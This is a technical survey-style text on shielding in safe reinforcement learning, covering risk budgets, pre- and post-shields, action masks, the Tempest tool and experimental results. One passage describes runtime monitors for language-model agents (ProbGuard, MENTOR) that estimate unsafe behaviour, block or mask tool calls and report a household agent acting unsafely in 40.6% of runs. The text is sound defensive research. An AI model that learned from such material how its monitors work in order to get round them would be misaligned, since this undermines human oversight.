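$$\sum_a d(a) \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\, b'(s') \le b \qquad\text{and}\qquad r(s') \le b'(s') \le 1 \ \text{ for every } s'.$$

Under the first condition, the budget must not rise on average. Under the second, the agent cannot declare a budget below the lowest risk achievable from a state, so the budget must be 1 in a bad state, where the risk is 1. The probability of ever failing is therefore at most the initial budget. This follows from the same argument that showed value-preserving actions to be optimal, with the budget in place of the state risk.

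Take the cart at the depot, and suppose that the environment always pushes in the narrow lane, so that the model is an MDP. The safety threshold is 0.2. A narrow trip ends in a crash with probability 0.1, where the budget must be 1, and otherwise returns the cart to the depot with a new budget $b'$. The first condition becomes

$$0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9\,b' \le b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b' \le \frac{b - 0.1}{0.9}.$$

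One narrow trip lowers the budget from 0.2 to 0.111. The trip leaves 0.111 instead of 0.1 because the budget is the allowed probability of failure among runs that have survived so far, and 0.111 of the surviving 90% is 0.1 of all runs. A second narrow trip lowers the budget to 0.012, and the shield blocks a third because it would need a budget of at least 0.1. The cart can therefore make two narrow trips, with a total risk of $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, and any number of wide ones, which leave the budget unchanged.

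The cart can also use up its remaining budget of 0.012 by randomising. It may take the narrow lane a third time with a probability of about 12% if it declares a budget of 0 afterwards. The total risk is then exactly 0.2.

In the two-hill example, a budget also lets the cart choose during the run which hill to take the shortcut on, whereas a memoryless multi-strategy had to fix this in advance. With a budget of 0.08, taking the shortcut on the first hill leaves about 0.032 for the second, which is enough for the ramp (0.02) but not for another shortcut (0.05). Taking the ramp first leaves about 0.061, which is enough for the shortcut.

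If the solver underestimated the state risks, as plain value iteration can, the agent could reach a state with a budget too small for any action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use upper bounds on the risks. They also require that, in every state, some action leads to next states whose average bound is no higher than the state's own. An agent whose budget has shrunk to the bound can then always take that action.

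The method covers only MDPs, and the 2026 paper lists stochastic games as future work. The safety argument would carry over to games if the first condition also had to hold for each of the environment's actions, with separate budgets for each action. In the original cart game, a cart that entered the narrow lane with a budget of 0.2 would come back with 0.111 if the environment pushed it, but keep 0.2 if the environment let it through.

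### Why budgets do not contradict the theorem

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the state risks are exact, the best strategy under the shield earns as much reward as the best strategy that meets the threshold. The 2026 paper makes the stronger claim that every safe strategy is admissible. This sounds like the combination that Heck and colleagues prove impossible.

The proof of optimality shows that a safe strategy can satisfy the shield by declaring, for each possible next state, its own probability of failing from there. These probabilities average to its current failure probability, so they meet the first condition, and they are never below the lowest achievable risk. If the strategy meets the threshold at the start, the shield accepts its declarations throughout.

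At the crossings, the cart starts with a budget of 0.5 and has to declare budgets for east and west that average at most 0.5. It needs a budget of 1 at a crossing to drive on with certainty. An agent that wants to drive on only in the east declares 1 for the east and 0 for the west. An agent that wants to drive on at both would have to declare 1 for each, and the shield rejects this before the cart sets out. In the proof of the impossibility theorem, the shield could not distinguish these two agents at the east crossing. Here their declarations differ before the crossing is picked at random, because each agent also has to declare a budget for the crossing that the cart may not reach.

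The declared split plays the same role as $q$ in the saturated shields, so the agent chooses its own shield but must do so in advance. If it declares $q$ for the east and $1-q$ for the west, it may drive on with exactly the probabilities that the saturated shield for $q$ allows.

Both results are correct, since they concern different kinds of shield. Heck and colleagues consider a shield that can be placed around any agent and receives only the agent's intended choice. A budget shield works only with an agent that can also declare budgets. Putting an existing controller behind a budget shield would first require working out the controller's failure probability from every state it might reach.

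The claim about admissibility also needs a condition when the shield uses a simplified model that merges several real states into one. A safe strategy might behave differently in two of the merged states but could declare only one budget for both. The 2026 paper therefore assumes that each history in the simplified model corresponds to only one real history.

### Learning how to divide the budget

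A learning agent must also learn how to split its budget. There are infinitely many ways to split it and to randomize over actions, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that the agent needs to mix at most two actions at a time. In their implementation, the agent's neural network proposes the next budgets, a preferred action and a fallback. If the preferred action fits the budget, the agent takes it. If only the fallback fits, the agent takes the preferred action with the highest probability the budget allows, and the fallback otherwise. For example, a cart with a budget of 0.012 that preferred the narrow lane would take it about 12% of the time, provided it proposed a budget of 0 for later steps.

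The tests covered six simulated tasks, with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.05, and used the standard learning algorithm PPO. In one task, an agent had to cross a 20 × 20 grid with lava in the way, and each move went in a random wrong direction 4% of the time. In another, a version of PAC-MAN with one ghost, the shield's model had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within the threshold throughout training in all six tasks. It learned somewhat more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly on the lava grids, where the unshielded agent headed straight for the goal.

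Two common alternatives, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, discourage failures by adjusting the learning process rather than by restricting individual actions. Both appeared to learn the safety requirement, but neither earned a good reward in every task. Very strict thresholds may put them at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated some of the tests with a threshold of 0.5. CPO then found the best strategy in two tasks, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian still failed to converge. These additional results are averages over only three training runs.

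An agent can stay within the threshold during training and still have accidents. The guarantee applies to each episode separately, so an agent that trains for 1,000 episodes with a threshold of 0.05 may fail in about 50 of them.

The split of the risk budget is harder to learn when the model is unknown. *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) replaces the computed state risks with estimates that the agent learns from experience. Safety then depends on how accurate the estimates are, and the method is guaranteed to preserve the best achievable reward only in deterministic environments, where each action has a single possible next state and the budget does not need to be divided. For environments with chance, *ProSh* suggests learning a separate function to estimate where risk is most worth taking, but leaves this to future work.

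## How a shield works with a learning agent

A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts its strategy. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed two places for a shield in this cycle. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is not allowed.

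### One step of the loop

The water tank example shows how the two designs differ. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The agent has to learn how to save energy, since nobody knows in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the valve has been closed for ten seconds.

1. Sensors report the water level, the position of the valve and, say, the water temperature.
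2. The shield maps this observation to a state of its safety abstraction, a smaller model that keeps only what matters for safety. Here it keeps the water level and the time since the valve last moved, and drops the temperature.
3. The shield looks up the allowed actions for that state. The only one is to keep the valve closed.
4. With a pre-shield, the agent chooses from this list. With a post-shield, the agent chooses freely, and if it tries to open the valve, the shield keeps the valve closed instead.
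5. The valve stays closed, and the shield updates its record of how long ago the valve moved.
6. The agent receives a reward that depends on the energy used, and updates its strategy. With a post-shield, the reward may belong to a different action from the one the agent chose.

A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the agent, which has more information about what earns reward, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of allowed actions. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

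The designer of a post-shield has to decide which action to substitute. Any allowed action is safe, but some are better for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the agent submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the first allowed one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead substitutes the allowed action that the agent rates highest. If the agent always takes its highest-rated action, it behaves the same as it would with a pre-shield.

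### What the safety abstraction keeps

The abstraction can be much simpler than the real environment. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a car drives around a block in an area of 480 × 480 pixels. The agent receives the car's exact position and heading, while the shield receives only which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. That is enough warning because the car moves 3 pixels and can turn 7.5 degrees per step, so its turning radius is about 23 pixels. For the water tank, combining the abstraction with the safety rules gives a game with only 602 states.

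The abstraction must cover every sequence of observations that the real environment can produce. It may also contain sequences that never occur, but then the shield blocks some actions to prevent dangers that don't exist. A faulty mapping in step 2 is worse, because the shield would look up the list for the wrong state.

### How a pre-shield becomes an action mask

Deep reinforcement learning software usually receives the shield's list as an action mask, which has a 1 for each allowed action and a 0 for each blocked one. The agent's neural network gives every action $a$ a score $z_a$. With the mask $m$, the agent picks $a$ with probability

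$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{m_a\, e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m_b\, e^{z_b}}.$$

Blocked actions get probability 0, and the probabilities of the others stay in the same proportions. In their survey, Könighofer and colleagues note that masked versions exist for several algorithms, including PPO and deep Q-networks, which makes pre-shields simple to add.

In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-term reward of each action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it moves this estimate towards

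$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The mask has to apply both when the agent chooses an action and when it takes this maximum. Otherwise, estimates for blocked actions, which the agent never gets to test, can distort the estimates for allowed ones.

### Which action gets the credit

Suppose a post-shield keeps the cart to the wide lane. The agent proposes the narrow lane, the shield sends the cart down the wide one, and the cart earns a reward of 1 for a delivery. Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action the shield chose, here the wide lane. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise advises training the critic, the part of an agent that estimates long-term reward, on the executed action.

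If the agent updates only its estimate for the wide lane, it never corrects its estimate for the narrow one. Suppose the narrow lane's estimate starts at 20, every trip earns 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The wide lane is then worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, but the highest estimate at the depot stays at 20, so the wide lane's estimate settles at $1 + 0.9 \cdot 20 = 19$. Taking the maximum over allowed actions only, as with a mask, removes this bias. Starting every estimate at 0 doesn't always work, because 0 is too optimistic in a task where every step has a negative reward.

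Alshiekh and colleagues also update the proposed action, in one of two ways. The agent can give it the same reward as the executed action, and so learn that proposing the narrow lane is as good as proposing the wide one, which is true only while the shield is there. Or the agent can penalise the proposed action, and so learn to avoid it without ever crashing. The penalty must not go to the executed action, or the cart would learn to avoid the wide lane. With either method the final strategy may still contain unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield after training.

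Algorithms such as PPO need more care, because they adjust the probabilities of the actions they have sampled. Suppose the agent proposes each lane half of the time and the shield always sends the cart down the wide one. The proposal makes no difference, so on average the probabilities should not change. But if the software records "wide lane" every time, and the total reward of each trip is negative, the simplest algorithm of this kind would make the wide lane less likely, and the agent would propose the narrow lane more and more often. For these algorithms, recording the proposed action and treating the shield as part of the environment is more consistent.

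### When convergence results carry over

Many learning algorithms come with a proof that they eventually find the best strategy in any MDP. The proof still applies with a shield if the environment and the shield together form an MDP from the learner's point of view, meaning that the next state and reward depend only on what the learner currently sees and does.

A shield with memory can violate this condition. In a grid world that Alshiekh and colleagues used, a robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, so the shield counts the steps. If the learner observes only the robot's position, the shield sometimes allows an action and sometimes blocks it at the same position. Adding the counter to the learner's state solves this but enlarges the state space. The learner doesn't need the extra information if the rule concerns only the current state, such as "never hit a wall",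 and the current observation determines the state of the abstraction.

Other shields store more information. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes a shield that learns about its environment during a run and becomes less strict as its estimates improve. The learner always sees the shield's current estimates and remaining safety budget. The budget shields of the previous section also add the budget to the state.

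The shield must also apply the same rule throughout training. For example, if a post-shield picks replacement actions at random, the probabilities must stay fixed. The PAC-MAN shield that relaxed its limit when learning stalled did not meet this condition, and neither does the online construction of Heck and colleagues, which may allow new choices after every episode. The convergence argument applies to such shields only once they stop changing.

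A learning agent can converge to the best strategy its shield allows and still do worse than the best safe strategy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two strategies are equally good if the shield blocks an action exactly when that action could lead out of the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe with certainty. In a finite model, this set is the zero-risk set. The shield turns any strategy the agent proposes into a safe one, so the agent cannot earn more than the best safe strategy does. It can earn as much because the shield leaves the best safe strategy unchanged.

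The theorem requires every episode to start in the safe set. It covers the final reward but not the time needed to reach it, and it does not apply to a shield that blocks safe actions because its abstraction is too coarse. In simulated robot tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, Oh and colleagues saw no violations during training, and the filtered agents matched or exceeded the final reward of agents without a filter.

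### Faster and slower learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in five environments.

| Environment | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid with bombs | no crashes, at most two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | faster learning, no violations |
| 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | no crashes | 0.6 s | faster learning, no violations |
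| Car driving around a block | no crashes into walls | 2 s | faster learning, no crashes |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without a rescued diver | not reported | same score, no violations |
| Water tank | no overflow, no running dry, three seconds between valve movements | under 1 s | same final strategy, reached much sooner |

The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game, the agent received only the screen images, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers directly from the simulator.

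Part of the speed-up in the grid worlds came from extra updates. An agent that ranked three actions could update up to four estimates in one step when the shield rejected all three. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties for rejected ones found the shortest route, while the others settled on a worse one. In the smaller grid, an agent with no shield but large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward.

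The 2025 survey by Könighofer and colleagues includes a similar experiment with PPO and an action mask. A drone delivers packages while a second drone flies nearby. In the shield's model, the second drone tries to cause a collision. On average over five training runs, the agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. The shielded agent never collided and needed a fraction of the training time. It had less to learn because the shield already handled the hardest part of the task, avoiding collisions.

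The survey also explains how a shield can slow learning. Visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalise to new situations, and a strict shield may keep it from exploring enough to find the best strategy. Post-shields are more likely to cause these problems because they overwrite the agent's choices.

An agent may also earn less because the shield blocks useful actions. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), agents played the two-player version of Snake described earlier, in which each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first. A shield with a risk limit of 0.01 kept the agent's snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of a collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first. An agent whose shield had a limit of 0.5 earned slightly more reward during training. Both agents still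 earned more than one without a shield.

### Removing the shield after training

The same study tested whether shielded agents had learned to be safe. Könighofer and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps with a reward that encouraged the risky move of cutting off the other snake. One group trained without a shield, one with a shield, and one with an "informed" shield that also gave the agent a penalty of 100 for each blocked action. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one.

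| Training | Wins without shield | Average reward without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.1 | 913 | 96.0 |
| Shield, risk limit 0.01 | 698 | 39.1 | 906 | 93.3 |
| Informed shield, risk limit 0.01 | 776 | 60.3 | 919 | 97.5 |
| Informed shield, risk limit 0.5 | 741 | 45.1 | 925 | 96.9 |

The agents trained with a shield had come to rely on it. When it was removed, they won fewer games than the agent trained without one, and the penalties made up only part of the difference. With a shield, all four strategies did about equally well, with differences small enough to be due to chance. A more cautious agent, which earned no reward for cutting off its opponent, showed the same pattern.

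The agent trained without a shield had learned from its collisions. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that penalties were a poor substitute because the shield blocks an action well before the collision it might cause, so the agent has trouble connecting the two. An action mask seems likely to cause a similar problem, since the agent never samples a blocked action and so never directly corrects that action's score. Once the mask is removed, the agent chooses among actions that include some whose scores training has hardly influenced. These results come from a single game, but the effect is large.

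*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that the shield may be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal strategy. This can work if the final strategy is a fixed table that lists one allowed action for each state, because the table already contains the shield's restrictions. But if the strategy is a neural network, Könighofer and colleagues conclude from the experiments with Snake that the shield has to remain active after training.

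### Computing the shield while the agent moves

Most shields compute the allowed actions for every state in advance, which can take hours, as it did for the largest PAC-MAN maze. An online shield analyses only the states the agent may reach by its next decision, and does so while the agent is carrying out the previous one.

In Snake, when the agent's snake enters a corridor, the program builds a small MDP from the current positions of both snakes. The MDP covers all the moves the other snake might make before the agent's snake reaches the next crossing, and then all the moves of both snakes for another $h$ steps. For each corridor leading away from the crossing, the program computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision. This is the action risk with a finite look-ahead, averaged over the places where the other snake might be when the agent's snake reaches the crossing.

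The average can be misleading. For example, a corridor might have a risk of 0.2 if the other snake turns left and 0 if it turns right, so the average is 0.1 if both turns are equally likely. Once the other snake has turned, the program can repeat the calculation and replace 0.1 with the correct value. This update is quick because the program can reuse most of the earlier results.

The computing times given earlier, which grew quickly with the look-ahead, come from 200 computations for each setting. Lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 changed the times only slightly. Even the longest look-ahead, nearly 30 steps, would be practical in a factory where each task takes a robot several minutes. Könighofer and colleagues estimate that computing the same shield in advance would take days, because there are thousands of decision states.

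The method has no guaranteed upper limit on its computing time, so the agent must be able to wait if the result is late. The method also needs time between decisions. If the agent has to choose at every step, there is almost no time to compute, and the number of possible futures grows much faster. Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points.

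### Language-model agents

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies probabilistic model checking to agents driven by large language models. The researchers tested it on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They recorded 30 runs of each task and reduced every state to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove was on. From these runs they estimated how likely the agent was to move from one simplified state to another, and the model checker PRISM used the estimates to compute the probability that a run would stay safe. Without the monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping it whenever the predicted probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but cut completed tasks to 10.4%. When the monitor instead added a warning to the agent's prompt, unsafe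 behaviour was 14.1% and task completion was 47.7%. Unlike a shield's model, this one contains no choices between actions, so it can predict what the agent usually does but not the risk of taking an action and playing safely afterwards. The paper's error bound would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs per task, rather than 30, so the measured improvement has no formal guarantee.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does use a solved game, although the game contains no probabilities. A language model translates a written manual, such as a company's rules for booking travel, into formal requirements. Solving a game between the agent and its environment then gives a strategy template like those described earlier. The agent acts by writing calls to software tools, and one version of the shield masks these calls as the agent writes them. It sets the probability of a word fragment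 to zero if the fragment could only lead to a forbidden tool, and raises the probability of fragments that lead towards unfinished duties. It then checks the completed call, because details that are acceptable separately may be forbidden together. This version raised the share of tasks that the small model Llama 3.1 completed correctly in all five attempts from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%, depending on the type of task. Another version blocks forbidden calls and explains the reason in text. On 44 airline tasks, it raised the same measure from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The template's reliability depends on the translation of the manual, which the method tests on examples but cannot prove correct.

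## What Tempest computes and how it is used

Tempest is a free program that computes shields. Pranger and colleagues developed it at Graz University of Technology, building on Storm, a model checker, or program that computes the probabilities of events in a model. Tempest takes a stochastic game and a property that names the player to protect. It returns a table that lists, for each state, either the allowed actions or a replacement for each blocked action. Könighofer and colleagues used Tempest for the drone experiments described earlier.

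### From a game to a table

Users describe the game in the modelling language of PRISM-games. The cart game could look like this:

```
smg
player cart        [wide], [narrow]                endplayer
player environment [pass], [block], [push], [stop] endplayer

module lanes
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 depot, 1 wide lane, 2 narrow lane, 3 crash
  [wide]   s=0        -> (s'=1);
  [narrow] s=0        -> (s'=2);
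  [pass]   s=1 | s=2  -> (s'=0);
  [block]  s=1        -> (s'=0);
  [push]   s=2        -> 0.1:(s'=3) + 0.9:(s'=0);
  [stop]   s=3        -> (s'=3);
endmodule

formula crash = (s=3);
```

Each command gives an action, the states in which it is available, and the possible next states with their probabilities. The following property then requests a pre-shield:

`<PreSafety, gamma=0.9> <<cart>> Pmax=? [G<=14 !crash]`

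| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `PreSafety` | List the allowed actions in each state. |
| `gamma=0.9` | Allow an action only if its safety value is at least 0.9. |
| `<<cart>>` | Protect the cart and treat the other player as its opponent. |
| `Pmax=?` | Compute the highest probability that the cart can guarantee. |
| `G<=14 !crash` | The event in question is that no crash occurs in the next 14 steps. |

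At the depot, the wide lane has a safety value of 1 and the narrow lane has 0.9, which is just high enough, so the shield allows both. Each move by either player counts as one step, so 14 steps cover only seven trips.

Pranger and colleagues describe a property of this form as allowing actions that do not cause a crash "with a maximal probability of 0.9". By their definition of the threshold, the shield accepts at most a 10% risk of crashing, not the 90% that this wording could suggest.

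A post-shield property differs only in its first part. With `<PostSafety, lambda=0.95>`, the shield replaces any action whose safety value is below 0.95 times the highest value in that state. The narrow lane's 0.9 is too low, so the shield would send the cart down the wide lane.

The 2021 paper shows sample output for a robot that shares a floor with a second robot. Each line starts with a state number and the values of the model's variables, such as the robots' coordinates. For one state, the pre-shield's entry is

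`0.9:(0 {e}); 1:(2 {w})`

which means that the robot may go east, with a safety value of 0.9, or west, with a safety value of 1. The post-shield's entry for the same positions is

`0{e}:2{w}; 2{w}:2{w}`

In each pair, the first action is the robot's choice and the second is what the shield carries out, so east becomes west and west stays west. East passes the pre-shield's limit of 0.8, so the post-shield must have had a stricter setting, and the factor of 0.95 above would give this result. Both kinds of shield take the same time to compute because they need the same safety values.

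### Optimal shields

Some requirements have no bad state to avoid. For example, a traffic-light controller can keep one road waiting for another ten seconds without disaster, but it should not do so all day. It is hard to say when a shield should step in, so an optimal shield balances the long-run penalty for poor behaviour against the penalty for interfering.

Researchers introduced optimal shields in 2019 for a junction with four incoming roads. Their model counts the cars waiting on each road up to a fixed limit. Each step has three parts:

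1. The controller proposes a green light for either north–south or east–west traffic.
2. The shield keeps or changes the proposal, and one car leaves each road that has a green light.
3. Chance decides which roads receive a new car, with all 16 combinations equally likely.

In most of the experiments, the behaviour cost of a step was the difference between the number of cars waiting north–south and east–west. The interference cost was 1 whenever the shield changed the light. The shield minimises the long-run average of

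$$w \cdot \text{interference cost} + (1-w) \cdot \text{behaviour cost},$$

so with $w = 0.4$, each change costs 0.4 and each car of imbalance costs 0.6 per step.

The opponent in this game is the controller, modeled as making the worst possible proposals. The 2019 paper makes this assumption because a trained controller may have faults, but calls it crude, since a controller and its shield usually have similar goals. A follow-up, *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), instead describes a shield that starts with an estimate of how the controller behaves and updates it during operation.

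The solution is again a table, with $6^4 \times 2 = 2{,}592$ entries covering six possible lengths for each queue and two possible proposals. It takes up about 60 KB, compared with about 3 MB for the neural network it corrects. In simulations with traffic like that used in training, shields with a small $w$ interfered often and made waiting times worse, because the network had more information than the shield and usually made better decisions. At $w = 0.4$ the shield improved on the network, and from about 0.5 upwards it never interfered. In rush-hour traffic, which the network had not seen in training, a shield with costs adjusted for the busier roads helped for most values of $w$ below 0.7.

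The shield helped most clearly with a badly trained network that worked well at first but then kept the main road on red indefinitely. It got traffic moving again with only 20 changes. However, the shield is optimal only for the simplified junction, and the measured waiting times are not guaranteed.

Tempest computes such a shield from a property like `<Optimal> <<shield>> R{"cost"}min=? [S]`, where `R` stands for an accumulated quantity, here a cost, and `S` for its long-run average. According to Pranger and colleagues, PRISM-games could solve games for long-run averages only if one of the players could reach, from any state and with probability one, every part of the game in which a play can stay forever. Many models of controllers do not meet this condition, and Tempest does not require it.

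### The warehouse experiments

Pranger and colleagues tested Tempest on models of a warehouse in which a robot works alongside other robots. The smallest model, with 2 × 3 shelves, had 5,184 states, and the largest, with 20 × 3 shelves, had 186,624. Ten times as many shelves gave 36 times as many states, probably because each state records the positions of two robots.

Tempest computed a complete controller and two shields for each warehouse. The controller makes the robot repeatedly carry packages from the entrances to the exits by short routes. The safety shield guards against collisions, with a horizon of 14 steps and a relative factor of 0.9. The optimal shield is for blocked corridors. It penalizes the robot for waiting and sends it on a detour once the penalty becomes too high.

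The paper plots the computing times instead of listing them, and its comparisons with other programs are mostly qualitative. PRISM-games stopped with an error on the controller. With a suitable model, PRISM-games could compute safe controllers comparable to the safety shield, but it took longer than Tempest. Tempest computed the traffic-light shields orders of magnitude faster than the 2019 program.

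### TempestPy and MiniGridSafe

Tempest was originally awkward to use for reinforcement learning. Most learning software is in Python, while Tempest is a C++ program that prints its table as text, so users had to write their own code to read the table and connect it to the learner. In June 2026, Tempest's developers released TempestPy, a Python library that does this for them. It works with Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments.

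*TempestPy*, Pranger's online guide to the library, shows how to compute a shield in a few lines of code. The user supplies a model file, a property such as `Pmin=? [F unsafe]` and a threshold such as 0.05. This property refers to the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, so the threshold now limits the risk. The same limit in the 2021 notation would be `gamma=0.95`, and copying a value from one version to the other would turn a strict shield into one that blocks almost nothing.

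Before training, the user adds a wrapper, a layer of code between the environment and the learner. The pre-shield wrapper passes the allowed actions to the learner as an action mask, while the post-shield wrapper replaces blocked actions.

The wrapper also needs a translation function, which maps each observation to a state of the shield's safety abstraction. TempestPy cannot check that a hand-written function is correct.

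MiniGridSafe removes this step for one family of environments. It extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with several sources of danger:

- Slippery tiles can move the agent sideways or in the direction in which the tile slopes.
- "Sticky" actions sometimes repeat, which imitates imprecise control.
- Other actors follow a list of tasks, such as going to a position, moving at random or following the agent.

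A single command translates a grid into a PRISM model. The environment and the model come from the same description, so they match without a translation function. If the grid contains adversarial actors, the model is a game in which they can choose the moves most harmful to the agent. Otherwise it is an MDP. In the developers' example, the adversary patrols a fixed route. The shield therefore guards against pursuits that never happen, but it would remain safe if the adversary left its route.

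Parts of this software were in use before the release. For TU Graz's *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 11* (2025), students used MiniGridSafe, the translator and Python bindings for Tempest to test how shields affect learning. The teachers supplied everything in a ready-made software container, whereas users following TempestPy's guide must first compile Tempest from source. TempestPy's repository has no packaged releases.

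### Why older shields from games may be unsafe

The 2026 release also added sound algorithms for stochastic games. Tempest previously had them only for MDPs, so a shield computed from a game could allow actions it should have blocked.

The problem comes from value iteration, which approaches the true risk from below. Solvers commonly stop when a round changes the estimates by less than some tolerance, such as one in a million, but the estimates can still be far from the true risk. Suppose the cart is idling on a slope. In each step, it rolls into a crash with probability one in ten million, reaches level ground with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Crashing and escaping are equally likely, so the true risk is 0.5. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to one in ten million. This change is below the tolerance, so the solver stops, and a shield with a limit of 0.05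 would let the cart drive onto the slope.

Könighofer and colleagues therefore require upper bounds when a solver cannot compute the risks exactly. If the upper bound on an action's risk is within the limit, the true risk is too. A relative rule also needs a lower bound on the risk of the safest action, because the limit depends on that risk.

Upper bounds are harder to compute in games because of loops. A solver that starts from a risk of 1 everywhere never lowers the value of the cart's depot, because the depot and the wide lane lead back to each other. A sound algorithm looks for such loops and calculates what the environment could gain by leaving them. The environment cannot leave the loop from the wide lane, so the algorithm can lower both values to 0. An MDP solver can find these loops once, in advance, but a game solver has to search for them repeatedly as its estimates improve, because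 which loops matter depends on how the players respond to each other.

Older shields are unaffected if the property has a fixed horizon of $h$ steps, because $h$ rounds of value iteration then give the exact risk, apart from rounding. These include the 14-step shields from the 2021 warehouse experiments. Shields that an older version derived from a game without a time limit are worth recomputing, especially if the game has long loops or some actions had risks just below the allowed limit. The new algorithms apply to safety properties, so they do not provide similar bounds for the long-run averages of optimal shields.

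### Training with and without a shield

The developers demonstrated the new software in two MiniGridSafe environments, using the learning algorithm PPO and averaging over five training runs for each setting.

| | Slippery cliff | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | slipping into lava, with a slip probability of 0.1 | another actor catches the agent |
| Model | MDP | stochastic game |
| Risk limits | 0.01 and 0.001 | 0 |
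| Rewards | 1 for the goal, −1 for lava | 1 for the goal, −1 for being caught, −0.01 per step |
| With a shield | high reward early, few accidents | learns quickly, keeps avoiding the adversary |
| Without a shield | reasonable reward, accidents throughout training | low reward throughout, steadily more captures |

On the cliff, the shields made the agent keep a minimum distance from the lava. The limits probably correspond to the number of slips needed to reach the lava, since two slips in a row have probability $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and three have probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$.

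Both results favour shields, but the comparison gave the shielded agents an advantage. They benefited from a perfect model of the danger, while the unshielded agents had to learn about the danger through accidents. In the adversary environment, the shielded agent therefore had little left to learn except the way to the goal. The developers did not compare Tempest with other safe learning methods or test the agents with the shield removed.

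### Which threshold the shield enforces

Tempest's developers write that a shield computed from a game "provably enforces the specified safety threshold" whatever the environment does. For a positive threshold, this holds for each action the shield allows under the limit, but not for a whole run, because small risks can add up, as they did for the cart that kept taking the narrow lane.

With a limit of 0.01, suppose the agent makes 50 choices in a run, each with a risk of exactly 0.01, and returns to a state with zero risk whenever it survives. The probability of an accident during the run is then

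$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

With a limit of 0.001 it would be about 5%. This reading is consistent with the cliff experiment, in which the shielded agents still had a few accidents.

The adversary experiment is different because its limit was 0, which holds for the whole run if the agent starts in a state with zero risk. Within the model, the shield then guarantees that the adversary never catches the agent.

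MDP users who want to set a positive limit for the whole run can use *Probabilistic Shielding*, a software module that implements the violation budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. It also works with Gymnasium.

### Limits and related tools

Tempest stores every state of the model separately. Its developers say this restricts shielded learning to small state spaces, and they plan to add symbolic methods, which represent large sets of states by compact formulas. Könighofer and colleagues say the best shielding methods can handle billions of states, but Tempest's explicit models do not scale to that size.

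Building the model is often the larger obstacle. MiniGridSafe generates models only for its own grids, so a user with a different robot or simulator has to write the PRISM model and the translation function by hand. The developers plan automatic translations for the robotics simulator Isaac Lab and for PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent environments.

PRISM-games can solve several kinds of game, according to PRISM's website, including games with simultaneous moves and games with clocks. It can also compute a strategy for a player. Dräger and colleagues built their multi-strategies on PRISM-games, but the program does not export sets of allowed actions for use as a shield.

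Neither program is designed for systems whose state changes continuously, such as a ball in flight or the voltage in a circuit. For these, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *UPPAAL COSHY*, present a tool that divides the state space into a grid of cells. It works as follows:

1. Take evenly spaced sample points from each cell, and mark the cell as unsafe if any of them violates the safety requirement.
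2. Simulate each action from every sample point until the next decision, and record which cells the system reaches.
3. Solve a safety game on the cells, where an action is allowed only if all the recorded cells are safe.
4. Merge neighbouring cells that have the same allowed actions into larger rectangular regions.

The last step compresses the regions into a decision tree, which finds the allowed actions through a series of tests such as "is the speed below 3?". The compression does not change which actions the shield allows, and Brorholt and colleagues consider it crucial for small devices built into machines.

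| Model | Cells | Time to compute shield | Regions after merging | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
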